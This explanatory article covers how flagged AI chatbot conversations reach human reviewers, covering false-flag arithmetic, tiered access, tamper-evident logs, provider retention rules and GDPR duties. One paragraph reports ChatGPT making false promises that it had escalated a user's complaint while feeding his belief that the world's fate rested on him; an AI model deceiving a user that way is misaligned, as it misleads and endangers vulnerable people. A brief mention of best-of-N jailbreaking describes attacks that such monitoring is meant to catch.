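# Human review of flagged AI conversations when users are owed confidentiality

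## How a flagged conversation reaches a person

Companies that offer AI chatbots, including OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, use software to check users' conversations for signs of serious harm, such as planned violence, risk of suicide, sexual exploitation of children, or preparation of a cyberattack. When the software finds such signs, it adds a flag, an automated mark showing that a conversation or account may involve serious harm or a breach of the rules. Some flags need a person's judgement. For these, a reviewer authorised by the company to read flagged material opens the conversation, which the user probably thought was private, and decides what to do about it.

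A flagged conversation follows an escalation path, a fixed sequence of steps that takes it from software to a reviewer, then to a specialist, and sometimes to someone outside the company. The companies promise some form of confidentiality, and people tell chatbots things they would not tell a colleague. A good escalation path brings the few dangerous conversations to the right person and leaves the rest unread.

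### One conversation, step by step

*Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, April 2026) describes how a flagged conversation reaches a person at OpenAI. An invented case illustrates the process. Daniel, who has a paid personal ChatGPT account, has just lost his job. One evening he writes that his old manager is going to regret this. He asks whether a staff badge still opens doors after a dismissal, and what time the front desk of an office building usually empties. Two weeks earlier, in a separate conversation, he had asked for help with a thriller whose hero walks back into his old workplace with a gun.

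Software scans all of this first. OpenAI lists classifiers (models that score a text for one kind of content), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Hash-matching doesn't apply here because Daniel uploaded nothing. But a classifier might well flag the conversation as possible planning, because it contains a threat followed by two questions about getting into a building. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists user reports and notices from outsiders as grounds for a review.

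What a chatbot tells a user about escalation is not reliable. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) examined more than a million words of chats between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, whom it had persuaded over nearly a month that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Brooks wanted to report this to OpenAI, ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation internally and that his distress had automatically triggered a flag. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, counts these among its false promises. He also found that OpenAI's safety tooling repeatedly flags ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, but such flags don't prove that a person reads the conversation.

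The next step is contextual review, in which trained staff look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. In Daniel's case, that context includes the thriller. He may have asked the badge question as research for the novel, or the plan may have begun there. The reviewer cannot tell which from the flagged messages alone, and so has to read more of what Daniel wrote, including whatever else he confided. OpenAI limits reviewers' access, confines it to secure systems and holds them to confidentiality and data protection rules, but its post gives no figure for how far back they may read.

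If the reviewer finds forty pages of drafts and sees that the badge question belongs to chapter nine, the reviewer dismisses the flag and Daniel never learns of it. If the drafts stop after one evening and the questions turn to the manager's car, the reviewer may find a breach serious enough for a ban. In that case OpenAI aims to cut off access at once, which may include closing the user's other accounts and blocking new ones. Daniel can appeal. Lesser breaches can lead to a warning or a partial restriction. Most enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only the company and the user.

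A limited number of cases go on to a deeper investigation, where staff with more context and expertise assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. The company refers a few cases to law enforcement. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that count for a single quarter, with no baseline for comparison.

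### Why software cannot settle it and people cannot read it all

People writing fiction, doing research or expressing anger can use the same words as people planning harm, but their intent differs. OpenAI says it uses contextual review because automated systems can pick up a signal of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance.

Missing a dangerous user is just as much of a problem, and some dangerous users never write an alarming sentence. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) includes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave to reporters. Somebody asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question is ordinary, but together they may outline an attack. OpenAI has similarly described signals of self-harm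 and violence as subtle, spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary talk. A detector that looks at one message at a time will therefore flag the novelist but miss an attacker who spreads questions out. To do better, it needs to connect conversations over time, which requires somebody to keep the conversations or at least some record of them.

People cannot review everything either. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. Trained readers also do not always agree. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether a chatbot's replies to people in distress were desirable, they agreed 71 to 77% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Judging whether a stranger means what he typed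 is, if anything, harder than judging the quality of a reply, and the reviewer cannot ask him.

### Why most flags for a rare harm are false

Three quantities determine how much reviewers have to read because of a detector, and how much of that reading is wasted. The base rate is the share of all conversations that involve the harm the detector looks for. Recall is the share of those harmful conversations that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that actually involve the harm.

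OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that only about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thinking or intent. Signs of planned violence against others are probably rarer.

Take a million conversations, of which 100 involve a real plan to hurt someone, a base rate of one in 10,000. Let the detector catch 90 of the 100 and wrongly flag only 1% of the harmless conversations. That looks like a good detector. But 1% of 999,900 is 9,999, so the reviewers receive 10,089 flags, of which 90 are real. Precision is 0.9%, or one real case in every 112 flags. In general, with base rate b, recall r, and a share f of harmless conversations that the detector wrongly flags,

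precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is tiny too. The table adds two variations on the same million conversations. All the figures are invented.

| Detector and harm | Real cases | Real cases flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
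| Same harm, much stricter threshold | 100 | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| Original detector, harm 15 times as common | 1,500 | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |

The stricter threshold keeps reviewers from reading the conversations of nearly 10,000 harmless people, but it also misses another 40 real cases. OpenAI acknowledges this tradeoff and accepts some false positives to get useful recall. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The post gives neither precision nor recall for ChatGPT's own detectors, so outsiders cannot place them in the table. The last row shows that the same software is far more precise when the harm is more common, so a company that quotes one precision figure for all kinds of flag hides important differences between them.

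A second medical test can usually show whether the patient has the disease. The medical comparison fails in one respect, because the second test for a flagged conversation is a person reading it, which itself intrudes on the user's privacy. Each time a reviewer reads a private conversation that turns out to involve no harm, the result is a needless exposure. In the first row, the reviewers would cause 9,999 needless exposures to find 90 dangerous people. A second round of software, run before anyone reads, could reduce the number of exposures, but it would also miss some real cases.

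A reviewer who knows only that the detector flagged Daniel's conversation should start by assuming he is harmless, because that would be right about 111 times in 112. A flag alone is weak grounds for a ban and much weaker grounds for calling the police.

### Three kinds of account, three promises

Who may open a conversation, and whether there is anything to open, depends on the account its author used.

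Daniel has a consumer account, so his confidentiality depends mostly on the company's own promise. Anthropic tells users of its consumer plans that employees cannot access their conversations by default. The exceptions are when a user agrees to share a conversation as feedback and when designated members of the Trust & Safety team need it to enforce the usage rules. Anthropic can change this promise. But in places such as the European Union, data protection law requires companies to have a legal basis for handling personal data and to keep it secure, regardless of what they promise users.

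Business accounts are governed by a contract, and many reach the model through an API, which lets the customer's own software send text to the provider and receive a response. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it. These logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. In its services agreement, OpenAI agrees to use customers' content only as necessary to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Its business terms allow it to share confidential information only with employees, contractors and agents who need to know it and have accepted confidentiality duties at least as strict as its own. According to OpenAI's enterprise privacy page, as archived by ConductAtlas, access is limited to authorised employees working on engineering support,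 suspected abuse or legal compliance, and to specialised outside contractors.

A second document, the data processing addendum, addresses data protection law. When a business sends its customers' personal data to OpenAI, OpenAI handles the data on that business's behalf, and European law requires OpenAI to bind the people who handle it to confidentiality. ConductAtlas' *Confidentiality of Processing* records the matching commitment in OpenAI's addendum. All these contracts are between the provider and the business, so an employee who types something personal into a work account is not a party to them. The employer may also have its own rules about who can read it.

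Some business customers negotiate zero data retention (ZDR) in their contracts. Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines this as not storing prompts or the model's responses after the provider returns the response. Axios notes that OpenAI's ZDR controls do not cover consumers on its Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans, and Anthropic excludes its consumer plans too.

Zero data retention (ZDR) changes the escalation path more than any rule about staff access does. Software can still check a message as it passes through, and Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under ZDR. But the text that produced an ordinary result is not kept, so a reviewer could not read the conversation to find out whether the badge question was for a novel. Part of the job moves to customers, whom OpenAI makes responsible for ensuring that their own users follow the rules.

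"Zero" has exceptions, and they fall on just the conversations a reviewer would want:

- If a classifier detects a possible image of child sexual abuse, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, ZDR or not.
- OpenAI can also, on written notice, withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag, and have people read it.
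- Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years despite a ZDR agreement. Its most capable models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 among them, require 30 days' retention and are not available under the ordinary form of ZDR without its express authorisation.

Zero data retention (ZDR) roughly means that nobody will see a customer's conversation unless the provider's software flags it, not that nobody will ever see it.

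Doctors and lawyers owed their patients and clients secrecy before any of these arrangements existed, and they still owe it after pasting a file into a chatbot. For American health data, providers sign a further contract, a business associate agreement, under the health privacy law HIPAA. Anthropic then relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and does not have to delete the data at once. Its exception for flagged content still applies, so a therapist's note about a patient's violent fantasies could in principle trip a classifier, and the provider could keep it. Someone who tells ChatGPT what she would tell a therapist is protected by OpenAI's promise and data protection law, but not by a therapist's duty of secrecy.

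### Safety review and quality review

Staff also read chats to improve the model, independently of any flag. People often confuse this quality review with safety review, and a user who has switched off one may believe they have switched off both.

Quality review depends on the user's permission. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* explains that when a consumer lets the company use his chats for improvement, Anthropic separates them from his user ID before anyone reviews them, filters or obscures sensitive data, and restricts access to a small number of staff involved in training models. The user can withdraw permission in his settings, and incognito chats are excluded either way. The default is the opposite for business customers, and OpenAI does not train on their data unless they opt in.

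Safety review starts from a flag and needs nobody's permission. It soon requires the link to the account, because its possible results (a warning, a ban, in rare cases a call to someone who can help) all concern a particular person. Safety review can therefore only partly use the strongest protection in quality review, which is that reviewers don't know whose chat they are reading. A first reviewer could perhaps judge Daniel's messages without his name, but whoever closes his account has to know which account it is.

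If a safety classifier flags a conversation, Anthropic may use it to improve its internal safety models or for safety research, even if the user opted out of model improvement. Since most flags for a rare harm are false, much of this material will come from people who did nothing wrong.

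## Tiered access: who may open a conversation, and on what trigger

Because so many flags are false, companies try to let only a few people with a good reason read flagged conversations. They do this through tiered access, a set of rules that state who may open which material and the event, or trigger, that permits it. A trigger could be a flag or a customer's written request. In Daniel's case, sensible tiers would let a first reviewer open the conversation about the badge, and let an investigator open his older conversations if the first reviewer found cause. The engineer who maintains the database could not open any of them.

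### The parts of the design

By default, employees cannot open conversations with their ordinary logins, and software enforces this. A written rule against looking is much weaker, because employees could still open the conversations.

Once a conversation is flagged, the reviewer's search tool determines how much she can open. With a free search box, she could type in any name. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models to businesses through its Azure cloud, has its reviewers fetch material one item at a time, using the ID of a particular request to the model, which makes it hard to browse.

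Only a small, approved group may read flagged conversations. A company can train, vet and supervise twenty people far better than two thousand. But twenty people can review only a limited number of conversations, and OpenAI's small team already could not keep up with its queue. The obvious fix is to approve more reviewers, but that is also a privacy decision because it lets more people read users' conversations.

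Approval should also expire. With just-in-time access, a reviewer requests permission when a case arrives, and the permission expires after a set time. Without an expiry date, employees who change roles tend to keep permissions they no longer need. At Microsoft, team managers approve these requests, so a reviewer needs a second person's agreement before reading.

A stricter design would reserve the second person's consent for the most sensitive material, such as a therapist's notes or a user's entire history. That person would come from outside the reviewer's team, because a manager responsible for the length of the queue has a reason to approve quickly. The delay could be serious if a user is suicidal at three in the morning. An emergency exception could let the reviewer open the conversation at once and have the second person check the decision within hours. Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft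 describes a two-person rule for sensitive content in its public rules on reviewing flagged material.

Some review tools block copying, exporting and downloading. Microsoft's reviewers work on "secure access workstations", locked-down computers for sensitive tasks. A reviewer can still photograph the screen or remember what she read, but these controls make stealing thousands of conversations very slow.

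Finally, the system logs every time someone opens a conversation. Companies advertise this log more than any other part of the system, and people can easily expect too much of it.

### How a tamper-evident log works

A log entry records who opened which conversation, when, and for what stated reason. If the entries are just rows in a table, anyone who can edit the table can remove their own. A tamper-evident log makes such edits visible by using a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Each entry's hash covers the hash of the entry before it:

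hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, contents of entry n)

The software vendor 1Claw computes each hash in its audit log by applying the standard hash function SHA-256 to the previous hash together with the event's ID, the person acting, the action, the item and the time.

Suppose entry 41 records a reviewer opening Daniel's conversation, entry 42 records a colleague opening her neighbour's, and entry 43 records the reviewer closing Daniel's case. The colleague then deletes entry 42. Because the system used the hash of entry 42 to compute the hash of entry 43, anyone who recomputes the chain from entry 41 will get a hash for entry 43 that doesn't match the recorded one. To hide the deletion, she would have to recompute entry 43 and every entry after it.

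Someone who controls the whole log can rewrite the hash chain. They can also delete the most recent entries, since no later hash depends on them. A copy of the latest hash, kept where that person cannot reach it, such as with a customer or an outside auditor, protects against this. A rewritten chain will conflict with the saved hash.

Transparency logs develop this idea further. *Transparency Logs*, from transparency.dev, describes them as a way to present stored information so that all users can verify that they see the same entries. They usually offer an inclusion proof, which shows that a particular entry is in the log, and a consistency proof, which shows that today's log begins with yesterday's, unaltered.

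These measures protect the access log, but they do not stop a reviewer from opening her neighbour's chat. The log also misses any access that bypasses the logging software, such as an engineer reading the database directly. An authentic entry can still give a false reason, because the hash only shows that nobody changed the words "safety review" after the system wrote them.

A log also has to be read to deter anyone. If an auditor checks a random 5% of openings and always recognises an improper one, an employee who peeks once has a 5% chance of getting caught, and one who peeks 20 times has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰). Random checks are therefore decent protection against repeated snooping but poor protection against a single look at a former partner's conversations. Software can catch single looks more reliably by comparing every opening with the list of assigned cases and reporting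 any that don't match.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's rules for its most capable models are the best public example of tiered access, partly because Anthropic has rewritten them several times. On June 9, 2026, it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and began requiring that all traffic on models of that class be retained for 30 days. Anthropic promised to log all human access to the data and not to use it to train new Claude models or for any purpose unrelated to safety.

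The change affected businesses that had zero data retention (ZDR), but not consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule by citing attacks that are visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through.

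For these businesses, the rule created stored text that a person could read, where before there had been almost none. In return they got limits on access, so the exact wording of those limits matters. A copy of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* preserves the launch-day wording. By July the page had a new title and several new sentences.

| | Launch, June 9 | July |
| --- | --- | --- |
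| What lets a person read | A flag for potential serious harm, or the customer's written request | A "controlled access path", with a flag for potential harm as an example |
| Who may read | A small set of approved reviewers | The same |
| Copying | Tools prevent export, copying and downloading | No mention |
| Log | Records every access; reviewers cannot suppress or change it | The same |
| What Anthropic may keep after 30 days | Data in a safety investigation, or data the law requires it to keep | Data its automated systems have flagged, or data the law requires it to keep |

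The help page's launch wording allowed only two triggers. The July wording gives one trigger as an example, so there may be others, and it no longer requires the harm to be serious. It also omits the sentence about export. Anthropic may well still use the same tools, but customers can no longer point to a public promise about them.

The change to deletion probably affects the most people. An investigation presumably begins after somebody decides that a flag deserves one, but a classifier can flag a conversation on its own, and in the earlier example there were 112 flags for every real case. Under the July wording, a harmless conversation can be kept for longer than 30 days because the classifier flagged it by mistake.

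A customer cannot tell from reading the page whether these edits actually widened access. They may all have innocent explanations. Lawyers dislike absolute statements, and "for example" could cover something as ordinary as the customer's own request for help, which the launch text had listed.

The rules kept changing. The October version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* keeps the July wording on access and deletion but no longer refers readers to a technical white paper on the privacy controls. A separate page, Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes models added in November, specifies retention for "at least 30 days" with an exception for safety investigations, as the launch text did. A customer who reads both pages therefore finds two different answers about what happens to a conversation that software flagged but nobody investigated.

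Deleting a conversation's text may not delete everything derived from it. In 2024, Anthropic kept flagged consumer prompts for up to two years but kept the scores from its safety classifiers for seven.

Anthropic is temporarily offering eligible organisations zero data retention (ZDR) on the Fable models while it prepares a new system. Under that system, customers can hold the data and have their own staff review the flags, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

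### A log that the customer can read

Anthropic also lets certain business customers see when its staff read their data. Its *Access Transparency* describes a feed with an entry for each time an employee views one of the customer's messages. Each entry gives the message's ID, the time, the employee's department and a reason code. Viewing has two codes, one for a safety or usage-policy investigation and one for an incident affecting the customer. A customer that has stored the message IDs can identify which of its users wrote the message.

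The employee's name never appears, and an entry can take up to two business days to arrive. In a beta version, Anthropic also commits these entries to a signed, append-only log and supplies inclusion and consistency proofs that customers can check on their own machines. Customers therefore don't have to rely on the company to check its own log, though this covers only entries that reach the log. Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* describes a comparable service for its customers, which records the action, the time, the reason and details such as the staff member's location.

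Few people benefit from Anthropic's version. Eligible customers must request it, and it covers messages sent through the API, including those from the programming tool Claude Code. It excludes consumer plans, Claude seats that companies buy for employees, Claude models accessed through Amazon Bedrock, and companies that offer Claude to their own end users. If a start-up builds a counselling app on Claude and an Anthropic reviewer opens a session, neither the start-up nor the user would learn of it from this feed.

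Customers can also encrypt stored data with a key they hold. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* says that the customer can audit the key's use and remove Anthropic's access. The key's own records do not replace the log, because Anthropic's systems hold the key in memory for short periods and a single reading may not leave a separate entry. When Anthropic preserves a seriously harmful message, it re-encrypts the message outside the customer's key, so a customer under investigation cannot destroy the evidence by withdrawing the key. Anthropic notifies the customer when it does this.

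### Microsoft's abuse monitoring in Azure

A business can also buy OpenAI's models from Microsoft, which runs them on its own cloud. Microsoft now groups them with other models under the name Azure Direct Models. OpenAI does not receive the prompts, and only Microsoft employees may read them.

Microsoft describes more automated steps before human review than Anthropic does in its published description. Microsoft says classifiers first score prompts and responses for harmful content, and a second system looks for patterns over time, such as repeated attempts to get around the model's safeguards. By default, a sample of the flagged content goes to automated review, where an AI model may check the result without the monitoring system storing the text. An employee looks at the content only if automated review is unavailable or its confidence is too low, and confirms or corrects the classification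 under written guidelines.

Suppose the earlier detector's 9,999 false flags and 90 real ones go through automated review before a person reads them. If that review clears 95% of the false flags and wrongly clears 10% of the real ones, people read about 500 harmless conversations and 81 dangerous ones, and precision rises from 0.9% to about 14%. Reviewers read roughly 9,500 fewer harmless conversations but miss nine more dangerous ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the nine people were planning. These clearance rates are invented, and Microsoft publishes no such figures for its own system.

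Microsoft's human reviewers retrieve data by request ID, use secure workstations and need just-in-time approval from a manager. Microsoft stores the data separately by region, and only reviewers located in the European Economic Area handle data from models deployed there.

A company could combine the controls that Microsoft and Anthropic have published. Microsoft describes a second person's approval before a conversation is opened, but its documentation on abuse monitoring does not offer customers a record of that access afterwards. Anthropic offers some customers such a record, but its retention rules do not mention approval each time a conversation is opened.

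Microsoft also lets some customers opt out of human review. The option, called modified abuse monitoring, is for customers who handle highly confidential data or who conclude, as a law firm might, that they have no right to let Microsoft's staff read it. Microsoft restricts the option to customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme, and may apply stricter conditions for some advanced models. A two-person counselling practice would probably not qualify, even though its records are as sensitive as a hospital's.

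After a customer opts out, Microsoft stops storing its prompts for human review, which the customer can confirm in its account settings. Software can still check each prompt as it arrives, but Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. If the software finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the account, or ask the customer to accept human review again to lower the risk of restrictions.

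So opting out exposes the customer to a different risk. A Microsoft employee who reviewed the flagged text might see that it comes from a criminal defence file and correct the classification. Without that review, the customer has to explain the flag from its own records, which may also be confidential.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a reviewer with valid access went to school with Daniel and wonders how he is doing. If his conversation hasn't been flagged, the design works well because her login opens nothing by default, she has no request ID, and a manager would have to approve her request. If his conversation is already in the team's queue, most of these obstacles disappear because the flag is real, she belongs to the approved group, and the log will record a normal safety review.

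A business customer reading Anthropic's feed could not spot her either. The feed would show only that somebody in the Safeguards department opened a message, just as it would if the right person had opened it. Only someone inside the company can connect the opening to her name. The most useful controls against her are fairly routine: software assigns cases at random, reviewers cannot open cases assigned to others, and anyone who recognises a user has to hand the case over.

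**A reviewer who finds a different offence.** The flag on Daniel's conversation concerns violence. While checking whether the thriller is real, the reviewer reads that he has been selling his late mother's painkillers. The reviewer had every right to open the conversation, but it is much less clear what she may do with the information about the painkillers.

The argument for acting is that the company has rules against illegal sales and now knows that a user may be breaking them. It would seem strange to require a reviewer to ignore this, and hardly anyone would want her to if the conversation suggested something like the sexual abuse of a child.

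The argument against acting on unrelated offences rests on the base rate. If any offence counts once the conversation is open, a flag for violence becomes a general search of someone's private life, and about 111 of every 112 people searched had planned no violence. They would face penalties for small wrongs that the company would never have opened a conversation to find. People who write a lot of crime fiction would face the most searches.

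The second argument seems stronger for minor offences and the first for grave ones. This suggests that a reviewer should be allowed to pass on a new finding only if it is serious enough that a flag for it would have justified opening the conversation, and that a different person should decide what happens next. Neither company publishes such a limit. Microsoft's guidelines let reviewers correct the classification, which could mean replacing one offence with another. Anthropic's code for safety reviews covers any usage-policy investigation, so the entry would look the same for a planned shooting as for a few painkillers.

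The first two cases involve one reviewer and one conversation. A manager who widens the trigger for review can expose thousands of conversations without breaking any rule, because managers help write the rules.

The visible way to change access rules is to change the published wording, as Anthropic did between June and July. Its customer log changed too. In the June version of Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, messages were preserved only after a human review, and the log had two reason codes. By November it had four, and an automated system could start preservation by itself. Both new codes cover keeping messages rather than viewing them, and they give customers more information than the old ones did. The reasons a person may view a message stayed the same. Anthropic had described the set of codes as closed, though it had also said it would update the page if it added any.

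The less visible way to widen access is to lower the detector's threshold. In the earlier table, the strict detector flagged 150 conversations in a million and the original one flagged 10,089. A manager who switches from the strict detector to the original lets reviewers open 67 times as many conversations without changing the public rule that staff read only what software has flagged. Each opening still has a valid trigger in the log.

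The manager may be right, because the looser detector finds another 40 real cases. But the choice shouldn't belong to the person whose performance depends on finding them. A company can require its privacy staff to approve any change to a threshold, and record the change in the same tamper-evident log as the openings. It can also publish how many conversations people opened each quarter and what share turned out to involve harm. A sudden jump in openings or a fall in the share involving harm would at least prompt questions.

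### Who checks the log

Anthropic's retention rules do not assign anyone to read its log. Given the third case, the reviewers' own manager would be a bad choice, though a natural one. An internal audit team that reports to someone else would be better, and an outside auditor better still, but each checker who needs to see the conversations is one more person reading them.

Auditors can do much of their checking without reading the conversations. An auditor can see from the access log alone that a reviewer opened forty cases on a day when she was assigned twelve, or that she returned to the same account every Sunday. The auditor needs the text only to check whether the reviewer's stated reason for opening a conversation was true.

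Business customers with Anthropic's feed have a strong motive to read it, and they can check that nobody has rewritten their part of the log. They cannot compare reviewers or see other customers' entries. Daniel, like other consumers, has no such feed and depends on whatever checking the company does internally.

### What users are told, and how they can appeal

Advance notice is usually a general sentence in a contract or privacy policy. Microsoft, for example, states in its terms for preview services that authorised employees may review data that triggered its automated systems. Customers can learn from this that their data may be read, but not whether it has been.

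Whether anyone is notified after a review mostly depends on its outcome. When a review confirms that abuse has reached a threshold, Microsoft emails its business customer, who may not be the person who typed the prompt. In its documentation, Microsoft does not promise an email if the reviewer decides that the flag was false. Anthropic's feed is unusual because it shows that a conversation was viewed, whatever the reviewer concluded.

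A company has decent reasons not to tell every user immediately that a person has read their conversation. An attacker who is notified of each review can learn which wordings trigger the detector. A frightened person may stop talking to anyone after learning that a stranger has read what she wrote. These reasons weaken with time, and they are weakest for false flags, where there is no investigation to protect. The company could send a short notice some months after dismissing a flag. Most of these notices would go to innocent people, which would embarrass the company but is also the argument for sending them.

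An appeal normally concerns the penalty. OpenAI lets banned users appeal, and Microsoft typically gives customers a chance to explain or fix the problem before it suspends them, unless the abuse is severe or recurring. Neither process lets users challenge the decision to read their conversation, and users who are never told that someone read it have no way to object.

Deletion can also undermine appeals. If Daniel wants to show that the badge question came from chapter nine, somebody needs access to chapter nine. A company that kept only the flagged exchange would have deleted the evidence in his favor. It should therefore preserve the surrounding context for as long as an appeal is possible. If Daniel appeals, a reviewer who did not make the first decision should read that context, which is another intrusion but one he has requested.

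### The European duty to inform

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to tell people what it will use their data for and which recipients, or kinds of recipient, will get it. The controller must do this when it collects the data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified this duty in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. An EU banking authority had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank and passed some to a consulting firm with codes in place of names. The authority argued that the firm could not tell who had written the comments. Constantin (2026) writes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that, under the ruling, the duty to inform applies before any transfer and courts judge it from the controller's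 point of view. The case arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions, which closely match the GDPR on this point.

So a company cannot skip the notice by removing names before outsiders read a conversation. Constantin applies the ruling to OpenAI, which pays contractors to rate real ChatGPT conversations with the usernames removed. The news site 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that humans may read their chats, and OpenAI pointed to a help page after the article was published. Those contractors review quality, but the same reasoning would cover outside contractors who review flagged conversations.

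In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the same court held that a company's own employees do not count as recipients when they look at data on the controller's instructions. It also held that people have a right to learn when and for what purpose staff consulted their data, but generally not the employees' names, unless they need the names to exercise their other rights.

That second ruling closely fits the case of the access log. A ChatGPT or Claude user in Europe could ask the company for the dates and purposes of any human reading, and a company that logs every access already has that information. The company might still object that answering would compromise an open investigation or someone else's rights, but that objection would be hard to sustain for a flag that a reviewer dismissed months ago.

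With business accounts, the duty to inform often falls on the customer. If a clinic sends patients' messages to a model, the clinic normally decides how the messages are used and is therefore the data controller, so it has to tell patients who else may receive them. It can do that only if it knows the provider's current rules on human review.

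## Differential disclosure: how much each reader sees

Differential disclosure means showing each reader only as much of a conversation as they need to make their decision. Tiered access determines only who may open Daniel's conversation. A reviewer sorting flags, a psychologist advising on a difficult case and the person who closes an account make different decisions, so they don't need to see the same text.

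Differential privacy, despite the similar name, is a mathematical guarantee about published statistics. A company computes some result from a collection of conversations and adds random noise. The method is differentially private if adding or removing any one conversation would barely change the probability of any result. For a method M, two collections D and D′ that differ in one conversation, and any set S of possible results,

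P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) in S) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one conversation can affect the result, so a smaller ε means more privacy. A second number, δ (delta), allows for a tiny chance that this limit fails.

An escalation path needs nearly the opposite of this guarantee. Suppose a differentially private system with ε = 1 would raise an alarm 1% of the time if Daniel had never written anything. Since e¹ is about 2.7, including his conversation can increase that rate to at most about 2.7%, whatever he wrote. Such a system can estimate how many users write threats, but it cannot single out one of them. Differential disclosure singles Daniel out in stages, and it comes with no mathematical guarantee.

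### Six levels, one conversation

Suppose Daniel gave his old manager's name (Mark Ellis) and the office address, and mentioned that he hasn't told his wife he lost his job. A company could show his conversation at six levels, from least to most revealing.

| Level | What the reader sees | What the reader can decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Category and severity | Violence against others, possible planning, high severity | Which queue the case joins and how soon somebody should look at it |
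| Group-level pattern | 340 conversations this week in which people who lost a job ask about getting into their old workplace | Whether the detector is flagging harmless people, or many accounts are doing something new |
| Automated summary | The user lost his job, is angry with a former manager, and asks about badges and reception hours. An earlier conversation was about a thriller with a similar plot. | Whether to dismiss the flag or look further |
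| Redacted excerpt | "[PRIVATE_PERSON] is going to regret this. Does a staff badge still open the doors after they let you go?" | Whether the words read like a threat, a joke or a draft, and whether a mild step such as a warning would do |
| Full transcript | Everything Daniel typed, including Ellis's name, the address and the remark about his wife | Whether to ban him, and how close any danger seems |
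| Account identity | Daniel's name, email address, payment details and linked accounts | Whom to contact, and which other accounts to close |

A provider whose staff cannot read the content might also receive only the category and severity. The group-level pattern across 340 people is useful for judging the detector, but it isn't enough to decide Daniel's case.

A reviewer needs to see less of Daniel's conversation to clear him than to ban him. If the reviewer dismisses the flag after reading a two-sentence summary, the intrusion ends there. A ban should require reading the full transcript, because a ban based on the summary alone would punish Daniel for what a model wrote about him.

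The level of disclosure can also differ between conversations in the same case. The reviewer might read the flagged conversation in full but see only a one-line summary of each older one. She could learn from the summaries that a thriller exists, then open that conversation without opening the one about the user's marriage.

Few decisions require a person to see who owns the account. A reviewer can order a ban under a case number while software matches the number to the account. Someone does need the user's name if the company is going to contact anyone outside the company, or if an investigator has to work out whether two accounts belong to the same person.

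### How Clio describes groups without showing conversations

Anthropic built the best-documented system for the group level. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool in which Claude reads conversations and analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them. It works in this order:

1. Claude reads each conversation and extracts "facets", which are attributes such as the language, the topic or the task the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information. Ordinary code computes simple facets such as the number of turns.
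2. Another model converts each topic summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the embeddings into clusters around a chosen number of centres.
3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again under instructions to omit anything private.
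5. Claude checks each description on a scale from 1, which identifies an individual, to 5, which identifies nobody. Clio removes the descriptions that fail.

Clio also arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to a narrower topic, such as help with a dark comedy. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, far less than any team of human readers would cost.

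The Clio paper reports a test of how accurately Clio could recover the topics of 19,476 artificial conversations. Clio put 94% into the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second artificial set about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. The paper attributes this partly to Claude's reluctance to write convincing harmful examples, but the lower figure is still the one that applies to the material safety reviewers handle.

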